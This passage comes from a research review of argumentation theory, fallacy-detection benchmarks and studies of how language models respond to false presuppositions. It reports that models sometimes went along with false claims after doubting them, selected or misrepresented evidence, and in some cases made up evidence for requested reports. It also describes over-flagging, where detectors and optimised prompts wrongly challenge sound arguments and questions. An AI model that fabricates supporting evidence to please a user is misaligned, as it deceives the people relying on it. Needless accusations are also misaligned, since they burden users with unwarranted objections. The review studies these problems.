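Macagno, Walton's co-author on some later work about dialogue types, accepts that the types don't describe whole conversations well. Macagno and Bigi (2017), in *Analyzing the pragmatic structure of dialogues*, argue that people set and change the goals of a conversation as they talk. They therefore apply the types to individual moves, which may span several turns or only part of one. Their labels are information sharing, persuasion, deliberation, negotiation and eristic. Inquiry isn't among them, so a developer who wanted to find the shift at turn 6 would have to add it.

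In one of their examples, a doctor asks how much water a patient drinks, and the patient says about half a litre a day. The doctor recommends at least two litres and explains how this helps the kidneys. The patient mentions having replaced wine with cola, and the doctor advises against that too. Nine turns contain information sharing, deliberation and persuasion, and the doctor's last turn alone contains two recommendations and an argument. All of it serves the single goal of agreeing on what the patient should drink. A program that raised an alarm at every change of dialogue type would interrupt this consultation needlessly.

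In a cross-examination from the O. J. Simpson murder trial, Simpson's lawyer openly asks a detective for facts while also building a case. He alternates requests for information with questions that press the detective to accept an interpretation, and the requests seem to set up those questions. If a user questions a model this way, it makes little sense to classify the conversation as only information-seeking or only persuasion.

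Macagno and Bigi distinguish relevant shifts, which help with the shared issue, from breaks, which interrupt it for an incompatible purpose. Their example of a break is a patient who responds to a doctor's remark about test results by asking why they have lost their appetite. The doctor soon drops the subject, but the patient may not have done anything wrong, since a lost appetite can be a symptom. A model should therefore find out why a user has changed the subject before treating the change as an attempt to derail the conversation.

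These excerpts show that goals mix, but not how often, or whether people argue differently when the type of dialogue changes. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) comes closer to answering the second question with two surveys, one of 189 people recruited online and one of 286 American students. Participants rated statements about what they usually do when they argue, such as "I try to find the truth" for inquiry. The students rated persuasion highest, at 82 out of 100, and quarrelling lowest. Their ratings for deliberation, inquiry, negotiation and information-seeking didn't differ reliably.

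Students who favoured seeking or giving information also tended to favour negotiation, deliberation and inquiry. This could mean that people don't distinguish these types of dialogue, or that some people are good at several of them. Quarrelling was more clearly distinct, and students who favoured it were more likely to admit to inappropriate behaviour in arguments. The surveys give little support to either side, because they measured how people saw their own habits and the researchers left shifts in real conversations to future work.

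### How much an argument should change a belief

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford think the theories of dialogue leave out the most important thing, how well the evidence supports the claim. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) discusses the textbook argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) compares it with the argument that a drug is safe because a leading medical journal has reported 50 studies that found no side effects. The two arguments have the same form and could occur at the same point in the same kind of dialogue, but the second is much better. If the drug had side effects, 50 studies would probably have found some, whereas nobody has a test that would reliably show whether ghosts exist.

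Their account uses Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. If h is the claim and e is the evidence, then:

P(h given e) = P(e given h) × P(h) / [ P(e given h) × P(h) + P(e given not-h) × (1 − P(h)) ]

P(h) is how strongly someone believed the claim h before seeing the evidence e, and P(h given e) is how strongly they should believe it afterwards. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, P(e given h) divided by P(e given not-h). If the evidence is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the ratio is 1 and the belief shouldn't change.

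When the evidence is someone's word, Hahn and colleagues include the chance that the source is reliable:

P(report given h) = P(report given h, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report given h, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same formula with not-h in place of h gives the chance of the report if the claim is false.

Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that the air filters cut sick days. The user then says either that a researcher who studies absence from work has endorsed the claim, or that the filters' salesperson has. Assume a reliable source would endorse the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, and an unreliable one would endorse it half the time either way.

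| | Researcher | Salesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the source is reliable | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of the endorsement if the filters work | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| Chance of the endorsement if they don't | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.14 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.46 |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| The model's belief afterwards | 61% | 23% |

Both are appeals to authority, but one should change the model's mind and the other should make almost no difference. Even if a reliable salesperson never made a mistake, this salesperson's word would raise the belief to only 23%, because this one probably isn't reliable. This suggests a defence against invented studies. If a user can't show where a study comes from, more impressive results should do little to persuade the model.

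Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine content and source in roughly this way. They gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues in which, for example, one speaker said a drug was safe because either one or fifty experiments had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Better evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and the combination raised them by more than the sum of the separate effects, as the Bayesian account predicts.

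The account also explains what is wrong at turns 4 and 6. At turn 4, figures from two offices could hardly prove that the filters did nothing, whether or not the filters worked, so the lack of such proof has a likelihood ratio close to 1. At turn 6, a reader who knew that the user wanted only favourable findings would expect a favourable report either way and would learn little from it. The word "neutral" misleads the reader into thinking a favourable report would be unlikely if the filters didn't work.

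The numbers in the table are invented, which is the main practical problem with the approach. A conversation seldom shows how likely a salesperson would be to endorse a false claim. Hahn and Oaksford treat the probabilities as degrees of personal belief, so two people can reason correctly and still disagree. Someone who started at 50% would end up at 86% rather than 61% after hearing from the researcher. A model could also choose numbers to justify an answer it had already reached, and the calculation would make that answer look more rigorous than it was.

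Rough comparisons are often enough, though. To see that the researcher's statement is stronger evidence, a model only has to compare how likely each source would be to say the same thing if the claim were false. This resembles the critical question about a source's trustworthiness, but the formula also shows that a dubious source should change a belief slightly rather than be ignored.

Bayes' theorem doesn't specify how strong a belief must be before we accept a claim. A user who raises the standard of proof hasn't changed the evidence, so the model can keep its estimate at, for example, 20% and report it. But to object that the user changed the standard, the model also needs a record of the one they had agreed on. Hahn and colleagues accept that procedural rules remain necessary even when we can measure the strength of arguments. If one party silences the other, for instance, nobody may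 ever hear the best argument.

### Are clear fallacies rare?

Boudry and colleagues doubt that lists of fallacies can separate good arguments from bad ones. They present defenders of such lists with a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If we define a fallacy strictly, as an argument that claims to prove its conclusion and doesn't, we will hardly ever find one outside a textbook. If we define it loosely enough to fit what people really say, it will cover many reasonable arguments.

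It is a fallacy to conclude that one event caused another just because it came first. But when sick days fall after air filters are installed, people usually think that the filters may have helped, which is a sensible guess to investigate. Hardly anyone would claim that the fall proves the filters work. Boudry and colleagues compare someone who feels sick after eating a wild mushroom and blames the mushroom with someone who recovers from a cold after taking a homeopathic pill and credits the pill. Both reason from the order of events, so naming the fallacy doesn't show which guess is better. The first is better because mushrooms can be poisonous, while homeopathic pills have no plausible way of working and colds get better anyway.

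They treat personal attacks similarly. A lawyer may properly point out that a witness shares an interest with the defendant, because people with a stake in a case tend to be biased. The argument would be fallacious if the lawyer concluded that the testimony must be false, but lawyers rarely argue that.

The evidence that clear fallacies are rare is thin. Boudry and colleagues point to the invented examples in textbooks. In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)*, Boudry (2026) describes himself as a former believer in fallacy theory, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his account of looking for real cases and finding almost none. He thinks students who have to find fallacies for an assignment stretch the definition. Replying to critics who called fallacies abundant, he complains that they offered no real examples. None of this evidence measures how common fallacies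 are, and collections of labelled fallacies from real debates don't settle the question either, because people hired to label fallacies may stretch the definition just as students do.

The Fallacy Fork also applies less well to the moves in the air-filter conversation than to the classic fallacies. A model can check a loaded question against the record of what each party has accepted, without judging the strength of an inference. Boudry and colleagues themselves grant that rules of discussion solve some of the old puzzles, such as arguments that assume what they are meant to prove. With moved goalposts, the record shows whether the user has abandoned an agreed standard, but whether they had a good enough reason is often a matter of degree.

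Boudry and colleagues also object to the labels because people use them to dismiss good arguments. Some people who deny climate change, for example, accuse scientists of confusing sequence with cause, and reject any mention of the scientific consensus as an appeal to popularity. Boudry and colleagues suggest instead asking what would have to be true for a suspicious argument to work. If a user dismisses a study because of who paid for it, the model could ask how the funding might have affected the result. The user may then give a good reason, deny having meant anything by the remark, or have no argument beyond the attack.

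This is good advice for a first response, but it doesn't mean a model should never name a fault. A user who is told "Your question assumes that the filters worked, and we haven't established that" knows what to fix. A label can explain a fault even if it doesn't prove there is one. Teachers of critical thinking have had a similar dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hitchcock worried that lessons on fallacies lead students to see them where there are none, while Anthony Blair replied that such lessons can work if they explain which standard each fallacy breaks. Blair has since concluded that the subject is too complicated for introductory courses.

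### What each view would have a model do

A developer who followed Walton would have the model track the conversation's purpose and ask the user before accepting a change to it. Under pragma-dialectics, the model would apply one set of rules throughout and focus on recording positions and agreed starting points. It would need to identify the kind of activity only when a rule's criteria depend on it, as with the neutral report.

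On the Bayesian view, the model would estimate how likely the claim is before and after each message and explain any change. Capitulation and justified revision would then differ in degree. If the salesperson's opinion justified a move from 20% to 23%, a model that stayed at 20% would have changed its estimate slightly too little, and one that jumped to 80% would have capitulated. A developer could reward the model for changing its estimate by about the right amount, but someone would first have to work out that amount. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci would have the model ask for the missing support and avoid the word "fallacy".

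These instructions conflict when someone makes a bad move with good evidence. Suppose the user asks at turn 5 why the filters worked better in winter, but attaches records from forty offices showing that sick days fell only where there were filters, and fell most in winter. The user is still treating it as agreed that the filters work, which the model hasn't accepted, so a model that only enforced the rules would object. A Bayesian model would probably accept the claim after looking at the records. The Bayesian response is better here because the user has supplied the missing evidence. The model can say that these records are the first good evidence that the filters work, and then discuss the winter figures.

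The opposite case is a polite user who breaks no rule of procedure but relies entirely on the salesperson's word. A model that checked only for shifts, loaded questions and changed standards would find nothing wrong. Pragma-dialectics does require people to apply argument schemes correctly, but Boudry and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide what counts as correct, which is most of the task. To decide that here, the model has to judge how much evidence the salesperson's word provides.

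## Whether models detect misuse or only recognise the type of argument

An appeal to authority follows the same pattern whether the authority is a climatologist or a talk-show host. To find the fallacy, a model has to recognise the pattern and then judge whether the speaker has used it properly. A model that can only recognise patterns will flag the appeal to the climatologist too. Most published tests of fallacy detection wouldn't reveal this error, because they contain hardly any sound arguments that follow the same patterns as the fallacies.

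### How researchers build fallacy benchmarks

To build a benchmark for fallacies, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024), in *CoCoLoFa*, paid 143 crowd workers to write comments on 648 news articles. In most tasks, the worker received the definition of one of eight fallacies and drafted a comment that committed it, with GPT-4 suggesting improvements. In the rest, the worker was asked to write a comment without a fallacy. These comments make up the "none" class, which holds 3,130 of the 7,706 comments.

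*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) merges several earlier collections, with 200 of the texts labelled by hand. It allows more than one correct label because readers can reasonably disagree. "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" may look like a sensible warning to one reader and an appeal to fear to another who knows that the virus doesn't spread that way. If "no fallacy" is among the acceptable labels for a passage, a model can leave it unflagged without penalty.

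In both benchmarks, each fallacy has a definite pattern, but the class without fallacies is a mixture of everything else. If that class contained only remarks like "What a sad story", a model could get a perfect score by flagging every comment that mentions an expert, and its false-positive rate (the share of sound items it wrongly flags) would be zero.

Yeh and colleagues knew about part of this problem. Two experts checked 237 of the comments and found 12 in which a worker who was supposed to write a fallacy had written a sound argument that only resembled one. Asking critical questions about every comment would have caught these cases, but Yeh and colleagues judged that too slow for a large collection.

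Definitions of fallacies can also cover reasonable arguments. Helwe and colleagues call an argument a fallacy if its premises don't entail the conclusion, which would include even a good appeal to an expert, since experts can be wrong. CoCoLoFa's definition of appeal to authority covers anyone who insists that a claim is true because a genuine expert said so, without offering other evidence, such as someone who cites Richard Dawkins on evolution. A model that learns this definition well will flag arguments that Walton would accept.

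### Seven pairs of arguments

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, wrote a sound and a fallacious argument for each of seven schemes. In one pair, the sound argument is that Steve has cheated in past exams, so we should doubt his claim that someone else copied his work. The fallacious one is that a chief executive was convicted of drink-driving at college, so we should doubt the company's sales report. Both arguments attack a person's character, but only Steve's record is relevant to the claim in question.

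GPT-4 distinguished the sound argument from the fallacious one in only two of the seven pairs when asked to name the fallacy or answer "none". When asked only whether there was a fallacy, it got five pairs right. It failed on the two pairs involving personal attacks because it labelled all four arguments fallacious. RoBERTa, a smaller model that Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence had trained on labelled fallacies, got three pairs right when naming the fallacy and one when answering yes or no.

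Fourteen arguments are too few to estimate an error rate, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the pairs test what the large benchmarks leave out, and a much larger 2026 study also found that a model's answers depend heavily on whether it has to name the fallacy.

### Sound arguments that follow a fallacy's scheme

In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (September 2026) first checked what the benchmarks' non-fallacy classes contain. Two annotators read 183 items without a fallacy label from CoCoLoFa, MAFALDA and two other benchmarks, one drawn from Reddit and one from a debating game called Argotario. Only 3 were sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies, while 95 were other kinds of argument and 85 weren't arguments. The annotators agreed on 86.3% of items overall but much less often on which ones belonged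 in the smallest group, so its exact size is uncertain, though clearly small.

The researchers then made the missing arguments:

1. They took a fallacious comment from a benchmark, such as one that relies on a talk-show host's opinion about the climate.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a new, sound argument for the same conclusion on the same scheme, for instance by citing a climatologist.
3. It also wrote a sound argument on the same topic that used the scheme of a different fallacy, such as an appeal to what most people think.
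4. Another model, DeepSeek, removed arguments that had strayed from the required scheme or topic, or had changed a conclusion that was meant to stay the same.

This left 655 same-scheme and 738 different-scheme arguments based on CoCoLoFa. Singh and colleagues published them, with a smaller set based on Reddit, as Scheme Foils. Other researchers can run an existing detector on them without retraining it.

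ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the CoCoLoFa benchmark, flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's fallacy-free comments as fallacious, but 58.9% of the same-scheme arguments. A version trained and tested on Reddit comments flagged 5.7% and 62.0%, so the increase doesn't come from moving a model to an unfamiliar website.

Flagging might have increased simply because Gemini's writing differs from that of ordinary commenters. The different-scheme arguments help to rule this out, since Gemini wrote them too. The classifier labelled 85.9% of them with the fallacy whose scheme they used and only 0.4% with the fallacy in the original comment, so it was clearly responding to the scheme. For example, it labelled an argument about popular opinion "appeal to majority" even though Gemini had written it to replace a bad appeal to authority.

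The model flagged 93.5% of the different-scheme arguments overall, far more than the same-scheme ones, although both kinds follow a scheme it knows. A likely reason is that Gemini's instructions for the different-scheme arguments included checking that a reader could identify the scheme, which may have made the scheme more obvious.

Classifiers like the one Singh and colleagues tested can probably detect some misuse, but much less than their scores suggest. The classifier did not flag about 41% of the same-scheme arguments, whereas a similar model that Yeh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa missed only 11% of that benchmark's fallacies. Singh and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the classifier has learned which scheme an argument uses but not whether the argument uses it correctly.

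The benchmark is also partly responsible for the rise. Gemini was told to repair an appeal to authority by citing a relevant expert and adding as little else as possible. The result can still be a fallacy under CoCoLoFa's definition, so a classifier that flags it may be applying its training correctly. This can't explain the whole rise, because the classifier also recognised the scheme but missed that it was used properly with other fallacies, such as slippery slope.

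### Checks by people, and the study's limits

Three student volunteers, who didn't know how the classifier had responded, judged 72 of the same-scheme arguments and found 67 of them valid. The classifier had flagged 30 (56.6%) of the 53 valid arguments based on CoCoLoFa as fallacious. Hidden fallacies therefore account for very little of the rise in false positives. The volunteers saw the relevant critical question beside each argument, which made their task easier than the classifier's.

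A separate group checked 40 of the different-scheme arguments and accepted only 77.5%, so some of the flags on those arguments were correct. This doesn't affect the finding about labels, since a faulty appeal to popular opinion still isn't an appeal to authority.

Singh and colleagues also looked for suitable arguments that weren't written for the study. They hand-picked 25 candidates from the benchmarks, and the annotators confirmed 10. Together with the 3 from the earlier sample, this gave 13 arguments, and the classifier flagged 7 of them. It also flagged 21 of 110 arguments that used other schemes and 5 of 85 items that weren't arguments. The sample of 13 is small, but the results show the same pattern as those for the machine-written arguments.

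The researchers warn that the 58.9% would change with a different generator or prompt, so it can't be taken as the error rate of a detector in real use. The study covers only eight fallacies. The effect was weak for appeals to nature, where the word "natural" may itself trigger the label, and for false dilemmas, which don't fit Walton's schemes well.

### Newer models and the yes-or-no question

A classifier trained on a flawed benchmark may have learned its flaws. Singh and colleagues therefore gave the CoCoLoFa arguments to three general-purpose models without training them on the benchmark. In the first test, the models classified each argument as one of the eight fallacies or "none". In the second, they only classified it as containing a logical fallacy or not. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in the share flagged as fallacious, from the benchmark's comments to the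 same-scheme arguments.

| Model | Benchmark's comments flagged | Same-scheme arguments flagged | Change when naming | Change with yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 | −25.6 |

When given the list of names, both Claude models flagged more of the same-scheme arguments than of the benchmark's comments, while Qwen showed almost no difference. When asked the yes-or-no question, all three models flagged fewer of the same-scheme arguments.

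Singh and colleagues attribute the reversal to the need to name a specific fallacy. An ordinary comment seldom fits any of the eight fallacies, so a model that must choose a name often answers "none". When the model only has to answer yes or no, it can flag the comment without identifying what is wrong. Some of those flags may be correct, because a casual comment can contain a fallacy that isn't on the list. The same-scheme arguments were written with more care, and a model that flags them less often may be judging them better.

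The reversal weakens the case that large models can't detect misuse at all, but the problem with labels remains. When the three models had to name a fallacy, they gave the different-scheme arguments the name that matched the arguments' own scheme 70 to 86 percentage points more often than the name of the original fallacy. A model that labels a sound argument about popular opinion "appeal to majority" has recognised the scheme but not that the argument is sound.

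The effect was weaker in Sonnet 5 than in the less capable Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 gave the original fallacy's name to same-scheme arguments 31 percentage points more often than to different-scheme ones, compared with 46 points for Haiku 4.5. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and had them answer with only a label. A model that first worked through the critical questions might accept many more sound arguments, but the study didn't test this.

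### Touché's harder negative examples

Touché, an annual series of competitions on computer analysis of arguments, has tried to build a better set of sound arguments. For its *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), the organisers took Reddit comments and selected each sound argument because it resembled a particular fallacy. For example, they included proper appeals to authority as well as improper ones.

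Singh and colleagues' CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 16.3% of ordinary Reddit comments without fallacies, 26.2% of Touché's sound arguments and 42.9% of the Scheme Foils arguments based on Reddit. It may have flagged Touché's arguments less often than those in Scheme Foils partly because Touché's only had to resemble a fallacy, while the Scheme Foils arguments had to follow a fallacy's scheme and answer its critical question.

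In the official results from Touché (2026), the best system working from the plain version of the text caught 78.3% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 16.9% of the sound arguments. The organisers' language model baseline caught 77.4% and wrongly flagged 77.1%, so it was no better than guessing. Other systems caught more fallacies but also wrongly flagged many more sound arguments. One caught 92.2% of the fallacies and flagged 55.1% of the sound arguments.

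Naming a fallacy was easier than detecting one. The team with the best naming system had an F1 score of 85.9 out of 100 when choosing among eight types for arguments already known to be fallacious. The same team scored 75.1 at detecting whether an argument contained a fallacy, even though that task has only two possible answers. Yeh and colleagues' results on CoCoLoFa were mixed. GPT-4o scored higher at naming than at detecting with two of three prompts, but a small Llama 3 model scored lower at naming with all three.

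Touché also offered an "enhanced" version of the texts, on which the top detection score was 95.7, compared with 80.7 on the plain version. The higher score is weak evidence of detection ability, because Touché had the texts rewritten with knowledge of the correct labels, which makes the fallacies explicit. In the task page's example, a remark that two Hondas broke down becomes "all the proof anyone needs" that the whole brand is bad. Even a simple model based on word counts scored 88.4 on the enhanced texts, higher than any system scored on the plain ones.

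### How often a flag would be right

How useful a detector is also depends on how common fallacies are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 arguments are fallacious and a detector catches 80 of them.

| False-positive rate | Fallacies flagged | Sound arguments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 80 | 149 | 35% |
| 58.9% | 80 | 530 | 13% |

The second row is a worst case because it assumes every sound argument follows a fallacy's scheme. If only a tenth of them did and the rest were like the benchmark's comments, about 30% of flags would be correct. But people in disputes often cite experts, draw analogies and warn about consequences, so such arguments are probably more common there than in a comment section.

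The winning system at Touché performed almost exactly like the detector in the first row. In the competition, 82% of its flags were correct, because about half of the arguments were fallacious. If only 10% of the arguments had been fallacious, that figure would have dropped to 34%.

Results on real comments are not reassuring either. Yeh and colleagues tested several models on 500 *New York Times* comments labelled by one of their experts. With a simple prompt, 52% of GPT-4o's flags were correct when any kind of fallacy counted, and 21% were correct when only the benchmark's eight kinds counted.

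At these rates, a model that interrupted users to name fallacies would usually be wrong. A user who made ten sound arguments could expect one or two false accusations at the lower false-positive rate and about six at the higher one. In the example, the false-positive rate would have to be below 1% for nine out of ten interruptions to be right.

A developer could still use such a detector as a first step hidden from the user. If it flags an appeal to authority, the model can check whether the person cited is an expert in the right field, say nothing about the appeal if they are, and ask the user if it is unclear.

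### Training on edited arguments

If detectors overreact to schemes because their training data contains almost no sound examples, the obvious remedy is to add some. One method is counterfactual training, in which researchers change a few words of a fallacious argument so that it becomes sound, then train the model on both versions. "Two colleagues stopped getting ill, so the air filters work" might become "Sick days fell in forty offices with filters and not in forty without, so the air filters work." Since much of the wording stays the same, the model has to use the evidence to tell the two versions apart.

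Navyansh Singh, who led the scheme-recognition study, had earlier used minimal edits of this kind in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness* (2026). According to Singh and colleagues' description of that work, the bias that such examples expose is real and persistent. Edited examples may therefore help without fully removing it.

Singh and colleagues wrote the arguments in Scheme Foils from scratch instead of editing fallacious ones, because a detector that flags an edited argument may be reacting either to the scheme or to words left over from the fallacy. Those leftover words make test errors hard to interpret, but they can be useful in training, where the model needs to learn that they aren't enough to make an argument fallacious. Training on fresh arguments could also help, but nobody has yet shown that balancing sound and fallacious uses of each scheme lowers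 the false-positive rate. A fair test would have to use new arguments from a different generator, so that a model couldn't succeed by learning Gemini's style.

### From single comments to conversations

Most of this evidence concerns short texts that a reader can judge without more context. Yeh and colleagues asked experts to rate whether they needed more context to label a CoCoLoFa comment, and the average answer was 1.59 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. But nobody could identify the fault at turn 4 of the air-filter conversation without knowing what the user and the model had agreed at turn 2.

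Giving a detector more text may not solve this. When Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence added the surrounding sentences or the previous comment to their benchmark items, RoBERTa's F1 score for naming fallacies fell from 66.5 to 59.9, and GPT-4's fell from 51.7 to 50.8. This suggests that a detector needs to identify which earlier statements matter. It doesn't show that context is useless, because both models are old and the added text often had no bearing on the answer.

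Models that mistake a pattern for a fault could easily do the same in conversations. One of the patterns that Papadopulos and colleagues extracted for classifying fallacies is a question that presupposes guilt, such as "Have you stopped X?" A model that matched only the wording would flag this question even after the respondent had admitted to X.

A conversational version of Scheme Foils could test for this with the kind of pairs suggested earlier for training, in which the final message stays the same and the history changes. The respondent would have made the admission in only one conversation in each pair.

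## Whether models notice loaded questions and changes of goal

Researchers have tested models on loaded questions far more than on changes of goal. Most of their benchmarks use questions that assume something false, because anyone can check those assumptions against the facts. At turn 5 of the air-filter conversation, nobody knows whether the filters worked, but the user treats the matter as settled. A model could therefore do well on these benchmarks and still miss the fault at turn 5, although a model that misses plainly false assumptions is also unlikely to catch an unproven one.

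### Knowing a fact and correcting the user

Two studies from 2025 make up FLEX, a benchmark of false assumptions about politics. One examines how the wording of a question affects the answer. The other compares loaded questions with direct ones. For the second, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, took the positions of four German parties from an official voting guide. The direct questions asked whether a party held, or did not hold, a certain position. The loaded questions assumed the opposite of the party's real position. One asked whether voters had discovered that the CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. The CDU/CSU does not want this, but answering either "yes" or "no" accepts that it does.

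Seven people judged whether each reply to a loaded question rejected the false assumption, accepted it or left the matter unclear. They counted a reply as a rejection if the model said it didn't know enough to answer.

| Model | Direct questions answered correctly | Assumption rejected | Assumption accepted | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.6% | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% |
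| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% |

Llama did little better than chance on the direct questions, so it may not have known the parties' positions. But lack of knowledge can't explain all of GPT-4o's failures. The researchers asked six direct questions about each position, three in each of two forms. Where GPT-4o had answered all six correctly, it rejected the false assumption in all three of its replies to a loaded question only 53% of the time. Knowledge still helped, since GPT-4o accepted the assumption in all three replies 85% of the time where it had answered at most one of the six correctly.

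Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate the human habit of saving face, in which people avoid contradicting each other to keep a conversation pleasant. They cite the fact that GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6% when it was no. A bias towards "yes" would produce the same pattern, so politeness may not be the cause. Either way, teaching a model more facts won't be enough to make it correct users.

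Suspicion may also explain some of the successes. GPT-4o rejected false claims about the far-right AfD more often than claims about other parties, even where its direct answers showed little knowledge of the AfD's positions. The researchers didn't analyse replies to loaded questions with true assumptions, so the study can't show how often a suspicious model would challenge a user who was right.

### Whether reasoning helps

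The FLEX models answered without reasoning step by step first. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested six models with and without such reasoning. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests worded at five levels of forcefulness. The mildest asks whether the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile. The middle one states that this is widely accepted and asks for more evidence. The strongest tells the model to compile a report confirming it.

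The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model contradicted when reasoning. The average covers all five wordings.

| Model | Neutral question | "Widely accepted" | Demand for a report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 63.4 | 29.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0 | 69.5 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
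| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 74.5 | 60.7 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 76.4 | 58.8 | 73.7 |

On average, the models left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged, or 29% to 47% excluding the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing. Even when the user asked neutrally, the models failed to contradict 15% to 21% of the false claims. Much of the failure to challenge false claims therefore comes from missing knowledge or noncommittal answers, and would remain if users never presupposed the claims.

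With the strongest wording, the user asks for a one-sided document that readers would take for an ordinary report, which is closer to turn 6 than to turn 5. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, and the reasoning behind them. In 57% of cases the model had expressed doubt while reasoning. In 43% it had chosen supportive facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. In about 12% it had made up evidence, almost always when the user wanted an article or report. In many cases, then, the model had noticed a problem and gone along with the user anyway, as Claude Code did in the immigration experiment.

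Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most where the pressure was greatest. In response to demands for a report, the model contradicted 58.8% of false claims with reasoning and 45.3% without it. Part of Qwen 3 8B's improvement came from disagreeing more often in general. Its accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.2% on false claims but fell from 76.8% to 69.8% on true ones.

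### The price of challenging more questions

A person with cancer who believes a myth may give up on a treatment that would have worked, so doctors have good reason to want models that correct false assumptions. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 585 questions that contain such assumptions. In one, the writer's mother has advanced lymphoma and has heard from friends that no treatment will be done, and the writer asks what to expect. A good answer has to say that advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable.

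The researchers started from 994 common myths about cancer. One model wrote questions that took a myth for granted, another answered them, and a third checked whether the answer had corrected the myth. Questions whose answers left the myth uncorrected became candidates for the benchmark, and cancer specialists removed the unsuitable ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took a turn as the answering model.

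Of the 17 models tested, GPT-5 did best, fully correcting 42.1% of the false assumptions, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet at 40.0%. GPT-4o corrected 5.8%. The other models came from the same three families and from DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. These scores don't estimate how often models mislead real patients, since the benchmark consists of questions chosen because models got them wrong. The scoring was also strict, with no credit for answers that hinted at the problem without explaining it.

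Zhu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by improving the prompt with GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the mistakes a model makes with it. To measure overcorrection, they tested the prompts on 150 further questions in which the specialists had found no false assumption. According to the paper's abstract, the optimised prompts raised accuracy on the benchmark to 80%, but models reported false assumptions in 41% of the sound questions.

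Suppose 1,000 patients each ask one question and 100 of the questions contain a false assumption. At these rates the model would correctly challenge 80 of the 100 and wrongly challenge 369 of the other 900, so only 18% of its challenges would be right.

The abstract pairs 80% with 41%, a combination that doesn't appear in the paper's detailed results. With an optimised prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% and wrongly challenged 32% of the sound questions, while GPT-4o scored 68% and wrongly challenged 41%. The project's web page, *Cancer-Myth* (2026), repeats the detailed figures for Gemini, so the detailed results are probably more reliable. The table applies each set of figures to the same 1,000 questions.

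| Model and prompt | Caught, out of 100 | Wrongly challenged, out of 900 | Share of challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary prompt | 41 | 36 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, optimised prompt | 88 | 288 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, optimised prompt | 68 | 369 | 16% |
| Figures in the abstract | 80 | 369 | 18% |

For Gemini, the optimised prompt catches 47 more false assumptions but also wrongly challenges 252 more sound questions. It is worth using only if missing a false assumption is more than five times as bad as challenging a sound question. That could well be true for cancer treatment, where a wrong challenge wastes some of a patient's time and a missed myth could do much more harm. It seems less likely for office air filters. The optimised prompts also lowered scores on five standard medical tests.

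Models probably challenge ordinary questions wrongly less often than they did the 150 sound questions in this test. All 150 were written as attempts to include a false assumption, and models had judged that they contained one until the specialists disagreed. A plain question about a drug's dose would give a model much less to object to.

### Newer results on the same trade-off

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (August 2026) reported the same trade-off in a wider set of models and methods in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They used four benchmarks, including Cancer-Myth, to compare a plain request for an answer with prompts that warn about false assumptions, fine-tuning, and systems that extract and check each assumption. In almost every case, the methods that did better on questions with false assumptions did worse on questions without them.

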